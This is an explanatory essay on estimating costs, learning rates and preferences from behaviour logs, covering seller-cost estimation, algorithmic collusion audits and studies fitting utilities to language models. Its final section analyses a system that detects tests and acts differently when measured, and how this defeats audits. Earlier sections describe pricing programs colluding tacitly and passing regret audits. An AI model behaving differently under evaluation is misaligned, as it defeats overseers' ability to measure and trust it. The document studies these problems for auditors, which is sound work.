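Lomys and Magnolfi tested the method on two simulated sellers, each with five possible prices and five possible costs. The formula's tolerance is very generous. For a cost that occurs a fifth of the time, it allows a regret of 16 per cent of h after 500,000 rounds and 6 per cent after 4 million. The true costs had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. With 4 million rounds, the confidence region put the mean between 2.83 and 3.15 and the standard deviation between 0.83 and 1.61. With 500,000 rounds, the region included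 standard deviations as high as 9.30.

After 100,000 rounds, the simulated sellers' actual regret was only about a hundredth of the tolerance. When Lomys and Magnolfi based the tolerance on this actual regret, 100,000 rounds were enough to estimate both parameters precisely. But they could measure the regret only because they had simulated the sellers and knew their costs. An analyst who takes a tolerance from simulations is again assuming something about the algorithm.

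### Sellers of used phones

Lomys and Magnolfi applied their method to Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones. They collected daily listings from 4,980 sellers between July and December 2023, and estimated costs for the two largest sellers, which specialise in refurbishing phones. They treated each day that a phone was on sale as a separate pricing decision. To compare different phone models, they measured prices and costs relative to the price of the same model on another site, Decluttr. They used data from the whole marketplace to estimate the chance of a sale at each price.

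They also made stronger assumptions than in the simulation. They assumed that sellers faced stable conditions and could work out what other prices would have earned, so that the sellers' regret shrank in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Relaxing several of these assumptions gave very similar results.

The two sellers' average costs were between $56 and $91 below the Decluttr price. Their average markups were $21 to $45 for one and $25 to $51 for the other. Lomys and Magnolfi compared these figures with those of Gazelle, which buys used phones from the public and resells them. They estimated Gazelle's costs as its trade-in price plus 10 to 30 per cent for shipping and refurbishment.

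| Phone | Seller 1 markup | Seller 2 markup | Gazelle markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 13 | $29–53 | $42–69 | $82–136 |
| iPhone 12 | $52–76 | $37–63 | $84–114 |
| iPhone 11 | $52–76 | $32–58 | $58–83 |

Gazelle's markup was clearly higher on the two newer models, but its range for the iPhone 11 overlaps Seller 1's. These figures come from the November 2024 version of the paper. The abstract for an April 2026 seminar, Emory University's *Estimation of Games under No Regret* (2026), describes the same method and findings.

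The markups look plausible for a marketplace that new sellers can easily join, but Lomys and Magnolfi had no cost records to check them against. They also didn't know whether either seller used a pricing algorithm, so they chose the largest sellers, which they thought were the most likely to use one. If the sellers set prices by hand and regularly missed better ones, the true markups could lie outside these ranges.

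### What a learner reveals about its rewards

In both applications, the researchers knew most of the payoff in advance. An advertiser's profit is the value of a click times the number of clicks, minus payments, which the researchers could see in dollars. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is about what an observer who sees only the learner's actions can learn when the whole reward function is unknown.

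If the learner has no regret, the observer can find its best action but not the size of its rewards. Suppose a program can buy from three suppliers and always uses the first. It has no regret whether the rewards are 1, 0 and 0 or all one third. No estimate can be close to both sets of rewards, so in the worst case the observer's total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Finding a good action is easier, because the observer can guess that the learner's latest action is the best one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that someone who followed these guesses would lose at most one round's payoff more than the learner lost while learning.

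The observer can recover more from a learner that converges to noisy optimal choice, meaning it ends up following the usual choice formula with its true rewards. Suppose it eventually chooses the three suppliers 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time and has a choice precision β of 1. The first supplier's reward must then exceed the second's by ln(60/30) = 0.69, and the second's must exceed the third's by ln(30/10) = 1.10. The observer has to know β and fix the total of the rewards by convention. The average error in the estimated rewards then shrinks to zero if the learner's own estimates converge quickly enough, but it shrinks more slowly when the learner rarely chooses some actions.

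As with the two-state agent, the learner's mistakes show how far apart its rewards are. It continues to use the second and third suppliers 40 per cent of the time, so its regret averages 0.39 a round and doesn't vanish. If there are several states, the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

The negative result doesn't contradict the Bing estimates, because in the Bing case payments in dollars set the scale and changes in the auction showed which extra clicks were worth buying.

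An and Du (2026, *DIML*) try to recover the incentives, such as road tolls or subsidies, that a platform creates for several agents at once. For each candidate payoff rule, they calculate what every agent would have earned from every action, given what the others did. They feed these payoffs into a model of how the agents learn, and adjust the payoff rule until the model predicts the agents' next actions well. The mistakes agents make while learning can distinguish payoff rules that would lead to the same final behaviour. The method identifies only differences between payoffs, and it requires specifying how the agents learn, which regret-based methods do not. An and Du tested it on simulated agents, in groups of up to about a hundred.

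### High costs or collusion

A no-regret estimate can be badly wrong if sellers collude. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, buyers want 20 − p units a day at price p, and both sellers charge 10. If they compete, each undercuts the other until the price equals the unit cost, so the cost is 10. If they price like a monopoly, they choose the price halfway between 20 and the unit cost, so the cost is 0. The same prices are therefore consistent with a markup of either 0 or 10.

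The no-regret method gives the competitive answer. Each seller sells 5 units. If the cost were 0, each would earn 50 a day but could earn almost 100 by slightly undercutting its rival and taking the whole market, so its regret would be almost 50. If the cost were 10, undercutting would gain nothing and regret would be zero. An analyst who assumed small regret would therefore report a cost of 10 even if the sellers were colluding and their cost was 0. Lomys and Magnolfi say that their method mainly suits markets with many independent sellers, and that collusion is a major concern where few firms compete.

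A change in demand can separate the two explanations. If buyers start to want 30 − p units, competing sellers with a cost of 10 still charge 10, while colluding sellers with a cost of 0 raise the price to 15. This works only if the cost of an extra unit stays constant as output grows. If instead the tenth unit costs 10 to make, the fifteenth 15, and so on, competing sellers would also charge 10 before the change and 15 after it.

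A different change in demand would settle the question. In the table's third case, buyers want 30 − 2p units. They would still buy 10 units at a price of 10, but they are more sensitive to price.

| Explanation | Price if demand is 20 − p | Price if demand is 30 − p | Price if demand is 30 − 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, constant cost of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Monopoly pricing, no cost | 10 | 15 | 7.50 |
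| Competition, rising cost | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The three explanations now predict different price patterns. An auditor can use these patterns to tell the explanations apart only if the auditor knows how demand changed and the sellers did not switch between competing and colluding when it did.

### How pricing programs arrive at high prices

Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude. Hartline describes a 2020 study in which Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Such programs keep a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state, and these could base their prices on those of the previous round. They learned to keep prices high through tit-for-tat, with each program responding to the other's price cuts by cutting its own price. An inspector reading the source code would have found no sign of an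 intention to collude.

Programs that don't remember past prices can't learn to retaliate, but they can still end up with high prices by mistake. Hartline cites experiments by Asker and colleagues in which such programs reached competitive prices when they were given what every price would have earned, but settled on higher prices when they were given only the result of the price they had charged.

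*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that an even simpler method can have the same effect. Each firm fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, ignoring rivals' prices, then charges the most profitable price on that curve.

Suppose two firms have no costs and each sells 30 − 3p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. In the competitive equilibrium both charge 6, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 7.50. If the two prices have always moved together, each firm's data will lie along the curve 30 − 2p, and each firm will underestimate how many more units it would sell by cutting its price alone. The best price on this curve is 7.50, so both firms will charge the monopoly price.

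Baek and colleagues prove that prices can begin to move together even if the firms first choose them independently and at random. Final prices exceed the competitive level when the firms' average starting prices are similar and either all above or all below that level. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of starting averages meet this condition. Simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston gave similar results. But the outcome depends on how the firms experiment. Baek and colleagues cite two other models in which firms that keep varying their prices independently end up at the competitive price.

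Each of these programs maximises its own estimated profit. An analyst who knew the firms' costs and the true demand would see that the prices maximise joint profit, and might wrongly conclude that joint profit was the objective. The programs actually set these prices because their model of demand is mistaken. Rawat and Rust's point that beliefs and preferences can explain the same behaviour applies here.

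Traders in financial markets may also share an interest in high prices. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models a market maker and a trader that both hold the asset they trade, so a price rise makes both portfolios more valuable. Without communicating, the two can learn strategies that keep pushing the price above its fundamental value.

### Auditing prices for regret

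In the United States and many other jurisdictions, collusion is illegal only if the sellers communicate. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators test pricing data instead. A seller passes if its regret is small for at least one cost that the regulator considers possible.

Their test uses calibrated regret, also called swap regret, which is stricter than the kind defined so far. A seller has this regret if it would have earned more by charging some other price every time it charged a particular one. Suppose a seller's program charges a high price on half of all days and a low price on the rest. The table shows what each price would have earned on each set of days.

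| Days on which the program charged | High price | Middle price | Low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The high price | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| The low price | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The program earned 10 on half the days and 6 on the others, or 8 on average. The best fixed price, the middle one, would have earned only 6.50, so the program has no ordinary regret. But if it had charged the middle price on every day when it charged the high one, it would have averaged 8.50, so its swap regret is 0.50. The program could evidently tell the two kinds of day apart, and swap regret measures whether it made the best use of that information.

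Ordinary regret is too weak a test because a rival can exploit a program that passes it. Many such programs choose according to each action's average payoff over the whole past, so they react slowly when conditions change. In a game that Hartline analyses, the rival changes its behaviour halfway through play. The program keeps relying on averages from the first half, and the rival earns about 1 per round. The rival would have earned nothing against a player that always responded optimally to the rival's announced strategy.

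*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives a pricing example where this hurts buyers. One seller leads the other into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both earn more than they would under competition, yet their ordinary regret vanishes. Cost estimates based on ordinary regret would still be valid here, because their assumption holds, but small ordinary regret is not evidence that prices are competitive.

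The audit can need a lot of data. The required number of rounds quadruples if the regulator halves the regret it will accept, or if the program's least likely price becomes half as likely. The original version also required the program to have some chance of choosing each price in every round. Hartline and colleagues removed this requirement in 2025 by assuming the worst case for prices the seller never tried.

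Failing the audit shows only that a seller's prices were not close to the most profitable response to the market at any cost the regulator allowed. The seller may be colluding, but it may also have misjudged demand or be maximising revenue instead of profit.

The more serious problem for a regulator is that colluding sellers can pass the audit. Hartline and colleagues simulated Q-learning sellers that settled on prices above the competitive level. The audit found high regret when the regulator knew the sellers' costs fairly precisely, but low regret when the regulator allowed for much higher costs. The two sellers who charge 10 would also pass if the regulator considered a cost of 10 possible. If the regulator could rule out costs above 5, each seller's regret would be at least about 25 a day and both would fail. Hartline and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators investigate what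 costs are reasonable in the market.

A change in demand can also help to reveal collusion. When demand rises from 20 − p to 30 − p, the colluding sellers raise their price from 10 to 15. They would have no regret at the first price if their cost were 10, and none at the second if it were 15, but no constant cost leaves them without regret at both. The best compromise is a cost of 13. At that cost, each seller would have lost 15 a day before the change, and would have missed almost 15 a day afterwards by not undercutting its rival. The regulator could therefore detect the collusion without knowing the true cost, if the cost stayed constant and the sellers didn't change their algorithms because of the audit.

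## What have such estimates shown about language models?

A pricing program that learns from its profits leaves traces of that learning in its log. A deployed language model usually doesn't learn this way, because its weights stay fixed between releases. Anyone estimating its learning rate therefore has to define what "learning rate" means for such a model.

The step size used in training cannot be inferred from logs recorded after release, because those logs reflect only the result of training, and different step sizes can lead to the same result.

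An analyst could also compare logs from successive releases and measure how strongly complaints about one version predict changes in the next. This would give a kind of learning rate, but mostly the company's rather than the model's. New versions differ in training data, rewards and design as well as in their response to complaints, and a few releases a year provide very few observations.

Logs are more informative about adaptation within a conversation. A language model receives the earlier turns as part of its input, so feedback can change its later choices without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A learning rate fitted to such choices measures how much the newest feedback shifts the next choice. It doesn't imply that the model keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth, since the model can use any part of the whole history in its prompt.

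Researchers have estimated learning rates of this kind, as well as preferences and reward functions, but none of the studies below used indirect inference. The researchers ran their own experiments and recorded every payoff and choice, so most could calculate a likelihood. The others used a classifier, a linear regression or least squares.

### Learning rates in repeated choices

*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It tested Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic language model, on a gambling task. The model visited four imaginary casinos 24 times each, and on each visit chose between two slot machines that paid either $0.50 or nothing. The prompt listed all the earlier results. Schubert and colleagues ran the task 50 times and fitted a simple learner with the usual choice formula. The learner had separate learning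 rates for results that were better than expected and results that were worse. They used maximum a posteriori estimation, which picks the parameters with the highest product of likelihood and prior.

The average learning rates were 0.87 for good news and 0.10 for bad news. If the learner values a machine at 25 cents, a win raises the estimate to about 47 cents, while a loss lowers it only to 22.5 cents. Such a learner overvalues poor machines. If it kept playing one that won a quarter of the time, its estimate would average 37 cents, although the machine pays an average of 12.5 cents per play.

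The asymmetry depended on how the prompt described the task. When the prompt also gave the result from the machine the model had not chosen, the fitted learner responded more to bad news than to good news about that machine. When somebody else had picked the machine, the asymmetry disappeared. The figures 0.87 and 0.10 therefore describe Claude v1.3 only in one version of the task.

The fitted choice precision is also hard to interpret. Schubert and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, so the language model always gave its most probable answer. Sampling therefore added no randomness to its choices, and the precision parameter mainly measured how often the simple learner failed to match them.

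Later work suggests that a single learning rate is often too simple. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) compared eight learning models on similar tasks. Some had one learning rate, and others had separate rates for feedback that confirmed or contradicted the learner's expectations. The models also differed in how many choice precisions they had and in whether the learner judged a payoff partly by comparing it with the alternatives. Models with separate learning rates or precisions fitted best more often than models with one of each.

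Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. Each model chose between two planets for 100 rounds. In one condition, each planet yielded gold a quarter of the time, and in the other, one planet yielded gold three quarters of the time. The study used 200 runs at each of four sampling settings. A Bayesian method jointly estimated each run's parameters and their variation across runs.

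Typical learning rates were 0.09 to 0.22 when the planets were equally good, and 0.17 to 0.33 when one was better. Choice precision was almost exactly 5, the highest value the fit allowed, in nearly every condition. Wang, Ward and Zhang conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so a few lucky early rounds can commit them to one planet.

An estimate stuck at its limit may also mean that the structural model is wrong. Suppose a learner always visits a planet that pays off a quarter of the time, and counts each find as 1. The learner's estimate of that planet's value averages 0.25, and its estimate for the other planet stays at 0. Even with a precision of 5, the choice formula gives the learner at most a 78 per cent chance, on average, of returning to the same planet. But at the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched planets after only 3 per cent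 of disappointing rounds.

A habit of repeating the last choice would easily produce such persistence, but the fitted learner doesn't have one. Leaving out a habit can make learning look slower than it is, as with the two suppliers. Wang, Ward and Zhang argue that the high precision is real, but they also list misspecification as a possibility and suggest adding a tendency to repeat choices. Until someone adds it, the low learning rates are weak evidence that these models respond slowly to feedback.

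### Recovering a training reward

An estimate of a model's objective is easier to check when the researchers chose the objective themselves. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that scored text for toxicity. They used this reward in reinforcement learning to reduce the toxicity of two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs.

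For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic output from the retrained model with a toxic one from the original model. They looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic output higher by a clear margin. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that doesn't use a likelihood. The reward function was a weighted sum of the numbers the original model uses internally to represent a text.

The abstract reports up to 85 per cent accuracy "in predicting human preferences". This figure measures how often the recovered reward function correctly classified a text as toxic or non-toxic. In the main results, accuracy was 84.15 per cent for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger one. The researchers balanced their data between toxic and non-toxic texts, so guessing would be right about half the time.

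This accuracy doesn't measure how close the recovered reward function is to the true one. Both recovered functions classified texts slightly better than the reward model used in training, whereas a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes and had the same accuracy. In a smaller demonstration, where the model completed sentences with an adjective, the researchers also compared how the recovered and true reward functions ranked the completions. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean full agreement.

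Joselowitz and colleagues also gave the algorithm much of the answer by pairing toxic outputs with non-toxic ones, which indicated what quality of the text to look for. An auditor who didn't know what the training was meant to change would have to guess the right contrast, and would need the original model to construct it. The result shows that an analyst can infer a training reward from outputs when they already know what it was about, but not that anyone could discover an unknown reward this way.

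The recovered functions were still useful for training. On toxicity tests, new models trained with them did as well as or better than models trained with the original reward.

### The cost of a missed diagnosis

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated how language models weigh two kinds of medical error. They gave each model a patient's details and asked how likely the patient was to have a particular condition. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying.

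Analysts need the probabilities because decisions alone don't separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose a missed diagnosis is four times as bad as a false one, and deferring isn't possible. The best policy is then to diagnose the condition whenever its probability exceeds 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent, diagnosing it and ruling it out have the same expected loss, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. An analyst who sees a model switch at a stated probability of 20 per cent can infer that it treats a missed diagnosis as four times as bad as a false one. But if the model acts as though that probability were one third, the true ratio is 2.

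Yamin and colleagues used maximum likelihood to find the relative costs of missed diagnoses, false diagnoses and deferrals that best explained the decisions. They then counted how often a decision was the best one given the stated probability and the fitted costs, and repeated the count using the costs each model reported when asked directly. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched. GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Minimal are the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

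| Model | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, specific case | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 | 99.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 | 98.8 |

The models' own reports were poor guides to their decisions. They often gave missed diagnoses more weight, relative to false ones, than the decisions implied. The fitted weights did better, but they had an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions.

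A high score can also have a trivial explanation. In some conditions the models deferred almost every time, so a deferral cost near zero fitted nearly all their decisions. A rule of always deferring, regardless of the patient, would fit equally well, much as a reward of 1 for "go" explains an agent that always goes.

The estimates depend on the accuracy of the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10 per cent in these probabilities changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent. Changing the prompt used to elicit the probabilities also made little difference. Neither check would detect a model that consistently understated its probabilities, whatever the prompt.

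They then told the models which costs to use and estimated the costs again from the new decisions. The estimates usually moved towards the requested values, but GPT-5 High's moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings and GPT-5 Minimal's in 25 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's estimates moved in the wrong direction most often, and Llama's overshot most often.

The researchers also tested whether the fitted costs could predict the benefit of these instructions. They calculated what the total cost of each model's errors would be if it adopted the requested costs and kept its beliefs. The predicted improvements correlated with the actual ones at 0.56. When they instead used costs estimated from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91. The higher correlation suggests that a change in costs describes the effect of the instructions well, though it isn't a forecast, because it requires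 seeing the decisions first.

Another experiment was less favourable to the view that costs are stable. The researchers added the true probability of illness to the prompt, which should have changed the models' beliefs but not their costs. Predictions that held the costs fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, while predictions that let the costs change as well had a correlation of 0.75. The models became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, as if their cost of deferring had risen. Costs estimated under one prompt can therefore give wrong predictions of how the same model will behave under another, even when the only change is better information.

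### Reading utilities from token probabilities

For some models, the analyst can estimate the strength of a preference from the model's scores for possible answers instead of inferring it from choices. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the sampling temperature. This is the usual choice formula, with the score as the option's value and 1/τ as the choice precision. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) therefore treats the gap between the scores for the answers "A" and "B" as a gap in utility.

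The correspondence is exact for any set of scores, so even a model that always favoured the letter A would have "utilities" in this sense. The scores are evidence of a preference only if the gaps between them depend on what the options contain and stay the same when irrelevant details change.

Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's value was

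expected return − λ × average squared return,

where a positive λ means that the model dislikes risk. For seven open-weight models, whose scores anyone can compute, they estimated λ by linear regression on the score gaps. For five closed models, they used maximum likelihood on repeated choices. Measuring value in percentage points of return fixed the reward scale, so they could separate risk aversion from choice precision.

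All 12 models were risk averse, with λ between 0.003 and 0.011. Differences within this range can change which portfolio is better. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10, and another an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 25. Their average squared returns are 125 and 689. The riskier portfolio is better with λ = 0.003, when the two are worth 4.6 and 5.9, but the safer one is better with λ = 0.011, when they are worth 3.6 and 0.4.

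The models' choices passed several tests of consistency. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and circular rankings of three portfolios were rare. But when the two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one label. On a scale where 1 means that a model treats both labels equally, nine of the 12 scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove this bias.

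Adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others often changed the odds between the original two, and averaging couldn't correct this. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on a similar scale. The sign of a score gap is therefore more reliable than its size, which is a serious limitation for a method that estimates utility from that size.

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, λ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.0045, and its choices closely matched both targets. This shows that developers can give a model a measurable preference over portfolios. But they caution that a risk attitude measured on such choices may not describe the model's behaviour elsewhere.

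### When two questions imply different utilities

Language models also make judgements on other people's behalf. Some software prompts a model to estimate how much a customer would pay for various products, fits a utility function to the estimates and uses that function to choose for the customer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single utility function can explain such estimates.

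Researchers asked language models for the same information in two ways. Suppose a model puts the most a traveller would pay at $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and $450 for flight B, which costs $320. The traveller would gain $100 from A and $130 from B, so B's price would have to rise by $30 to make them equally attractive. If the model answers $60 when asked directly for that price rise, no single utility fits all its answers.

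Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, answered each of 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels 15 times. Ford and colleagues used least squares to find the utilities that best fitted the average answers, letting every item have its own value. They tested the remaining error by resampling the answers. For all six models, they could reject the claim that one utility function explained the answers for each customer and type of product.

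The typical error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the listed price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9 and 44.9 per cent for hotels. In 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two types of question clearly favoured different offers. Because these are differences between averages, asking each question more often wouldn't remove them.

Ford and colleagues assumed that an item's value doesn't depend on how much money the customer has left. They didn't put the same questions to people, who might also have been inconsistent. They studied the preferences that models attribute to customers, not the models' own preferences. Even so, the study shows a risk for any method that fits a utility to one type of question, since another type might have produced a different utility.

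### Do preferred outcomes act as incentives?

A utility can predict choices extremely well and still have no influence on other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people of different nationalities, saving the lives of animals of different species, and government policies. They fitted a utility to each model's choices in each area with a Thurstonian model, in which an option is more likely to be chosen the greater its utility advantage. On pairs left out of the fit, the utilities predicted choices with an average accuracy of 0.944, and the lowest accuracy for any model in any of the four areas was 0.889.

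The researchers then told the models that they were taking part in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Each model wrote two versions of an entry, one for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and one for an outcome near the bottom. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the versions without seeing the promised outcomes.

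Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the better outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' writing. It should have improved the writing if the fitted utilities measured something the models were trying to bring about. The table compares this result with three other changes to the prompt. The last column gives the number of combinations of model and task, out of 28, in which the first version was clearly better.

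| Versions compared | First version judged better | Clear improvements |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | – |

The results for appeals for effort rule out the simplest explanations, that the models were already writing as well as they could or that the judges couldn't tell the difference. The results for harmful causes show that a promised consequence can affect the writing. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so worse writing for a harmful cause may reflect that training more than a general tendency to work for preferred outcomes.

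Zhou and Ackerman also found that promising a high-ranked outcome didn't improve the writing compared with promising no outcome. This weakens the objection that both outcomes in a pair were often good, such as saving lives in one country or another, so a model might work equally hard for either. The models may instead have treated the sponsor as fictional. The experiment would then be weak evidence of what they would do for a real reward, but the original choices between outcomes were just as hypothetical.

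The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main result runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so a small effect remains possible, but not one as large as that of a direct appeal. An analyst who had seen only the 94 per cent accuracy might have concluded that the models were pursuing these outcomes, but the competition provided no evidence that they were.

### A useful description or a stable goal?

The evidence of stable preferences is better when models choose their own work. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. They fitted a score to each option by a form of maximum likelihood. Models chose the shorter of two versions more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work of similar length. Most models also strongly preferred abstract questions, like those they wrote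 about when given free choice, to questions from real users.

More capable models were less likely to have circular preferences among questions. The correlation between capability and the frequency of such cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding the models that strongly favoured one answer position. For tasks taken from different occupations, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested.

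Wang, Lobanova and colleagues call the preferences "strong, consistent, and stable". This is compatible with the result of the writing competition, because a model can reliably choose one task over another without working harder for an outcome it ranks highly. A tendency to choose certain tasks is useful to know, for instance when deciding which work to give an AI agent, but it is much less than a goal that guides the agent's behaviour across different situations.

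One way to test for such a goal is to estimate preferences in one situation and use them to predict choices in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, with three open-weight models and three games. In each game, a language model and a scripted partner decided how much to contribute to a common good or take from a shared resource. The structural model gave weights to the language model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It also allowed for short-sighted planning, random errors and, unlike the study of the two planets, a habit of repeating choices. The researchers estimated the weights and these other features together, using a likelihood-based Bayesian method.

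The researchers also estimated the same weights from 15 tests, ten established and five of their own design, in which the models made one-off choices such as how to divide money. All three models gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's payoffs in these tests, but in the games they gave close to zero weight to their partner's payoff and less weight to the environment. The preferences estimated from the tests predicted lower earnings than the models obtained in the last round.

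Estimates from one game did better at predicting choices in the other games, which is evidence that they captured more than the details of a single task. But these predictions used the estimated habits and errors as well as the preferences, so part of their success may come from a general style of play.

Abels and colleagues then instructed the models to adopt particular priorities and compared the estimates with those targets. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games, but some individual estimates were far off. For models told to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight should have been 1. It averaged 0.88 in a game about contributing to a public good, 0.99 in one about preventing a collective loss, and 0.42 in one about using a shared resource.

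The figure may be low because the models followed their instructions less closely in the resource game. Or they may have followed them, and the structural model may have wrongly estimated what they valued. This is plausible because restraint in that game can protect both the resource and a player's own earnings. Someone with only the log of that game would have concluded that the environment made up less than half of what the models valued, and could not have checked this against the instructions.

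## Which identification assumptions fail when the system reacts to being measured?

The language models in these studies were answering researchers rather than ordinary users, and some may have recognised this. An analyst can record behaviour only while measuring it, but usually wants to know how the system behaves the rest of the time. If the system behaves differently when measured, the binding function has a second argument and becomes b(θ, m). Here m is the measurement regime, the conditions under which somebody records the behaviour. It equals 0 in ordinary use and 1 in a test or audit.

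When the log comes from a test, the observed statistics approach b(θ, 1). If the analyst's simulated agent can't notice tests, the simulated statistics approach b(θ, 0) instead. In long samples, the estimate θ̂ therefore solves

b(θ̂, 0) = b(θ, 1),

and it equals the true θ only if the test leaves the statistics unchanged.

### A system that detects half of its tests

Suppose a system can either take some action or refuse. When it detects no test, its log-odds of acting are 2, so it acts 88 per cent of the time. When it detects a test, it acts 50 per cent of the time. If it detects half of the tests, it will act in 69 per cent of them overall. A simulated system that ignores tests also acts 69 per cent of the time if its log-odds are 0.8. The analyst therefore gets a perfect fit but estimates the log-odds as 0.8 instead of 2.

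The analyst could add test detection to the simulator, but would have to know how often the system detects a test. If the system acts half the time when it detects one, the combinations in the table all produce a share of 69 per cent.

| Share of tests detected | Share of actions when undetected | Log-odds when undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 25% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 88% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 98% | 3.7 |

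The estimate is biased if the simulator omits the regime, but with the regime included, the log-odds could be anything from 0.8 upwards. Even that lower limit depends on knowing what the system does when it detects a test, because a system that acted 88 per cent of the time in detected tests and 50 per cent of the time otherwise would produce the same log.

If detection varies independently from one decision to the next, the log looks exactly like tosses of a coin that lands heads 69 per cent of the time, so no other statistic can help. The log is more informative if detection lasts for a whole session. In sessions of ten decisions, the system would act about nine times in some and about five times in others. The standard deviation of actions per session would be 2.3, compared with 1.5 for the coin. The analyst could then see that the system has two modes, but not which of them its users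 encounter. A system that detected every test would show only one mode. It would act half the time under test whatever its log-odds in ordinary use, so b(θ, 1) would be the same for every θ.

### Who reacts, and what happens to the estimate

The developer who trains the system and the operator who runs it can also react to measurement, and each can break a different assumption.

| Assumption | Who reacts | Effect on the estimate |
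|---|---|---|
| The log and the simulation share one regime | System | Biased if the simulator omits the regime, undetermined if it includes an unknown one |
| Measurement leaves the parameters and payoffs unchanged | System or operator | Biased |
| The statistics settle to a limit | Developer | Undetermined if they never settle, biased if they settle at the developer's target |
| Nobody is aiming at the statistics | Developer | Biased |
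| The simulator reproduces any gaps in the log | Operator | Biased |
| Different parameters give different statistics | System | Undetermined |

The detected tests illustrate the first assumption. The second goes back to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that relationships estimated under one government policy are a poor guide to what happens under another. People take policy into account when they make decisions, so a new policy changes their behaviour, which changes the relationships in the data.

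An audit can have the same effect on a pricing program. Suppose a high price is worth 2 more to the program than a low one and the program's choice precision is 1, so it charges the high price 88 per cent of the time. A regulator then starts fining high prices, by an expected 1.2 each time. Once the program has learned this from its profits, the advantage of the high price falls to 0.8, and the program charges it 69 per cent of the time. The program hasn't detected anything, and it values profit as much as before. An analyst who left the fine out of the reward function would conclude that the high price was worth only 0.8 more than the low one.

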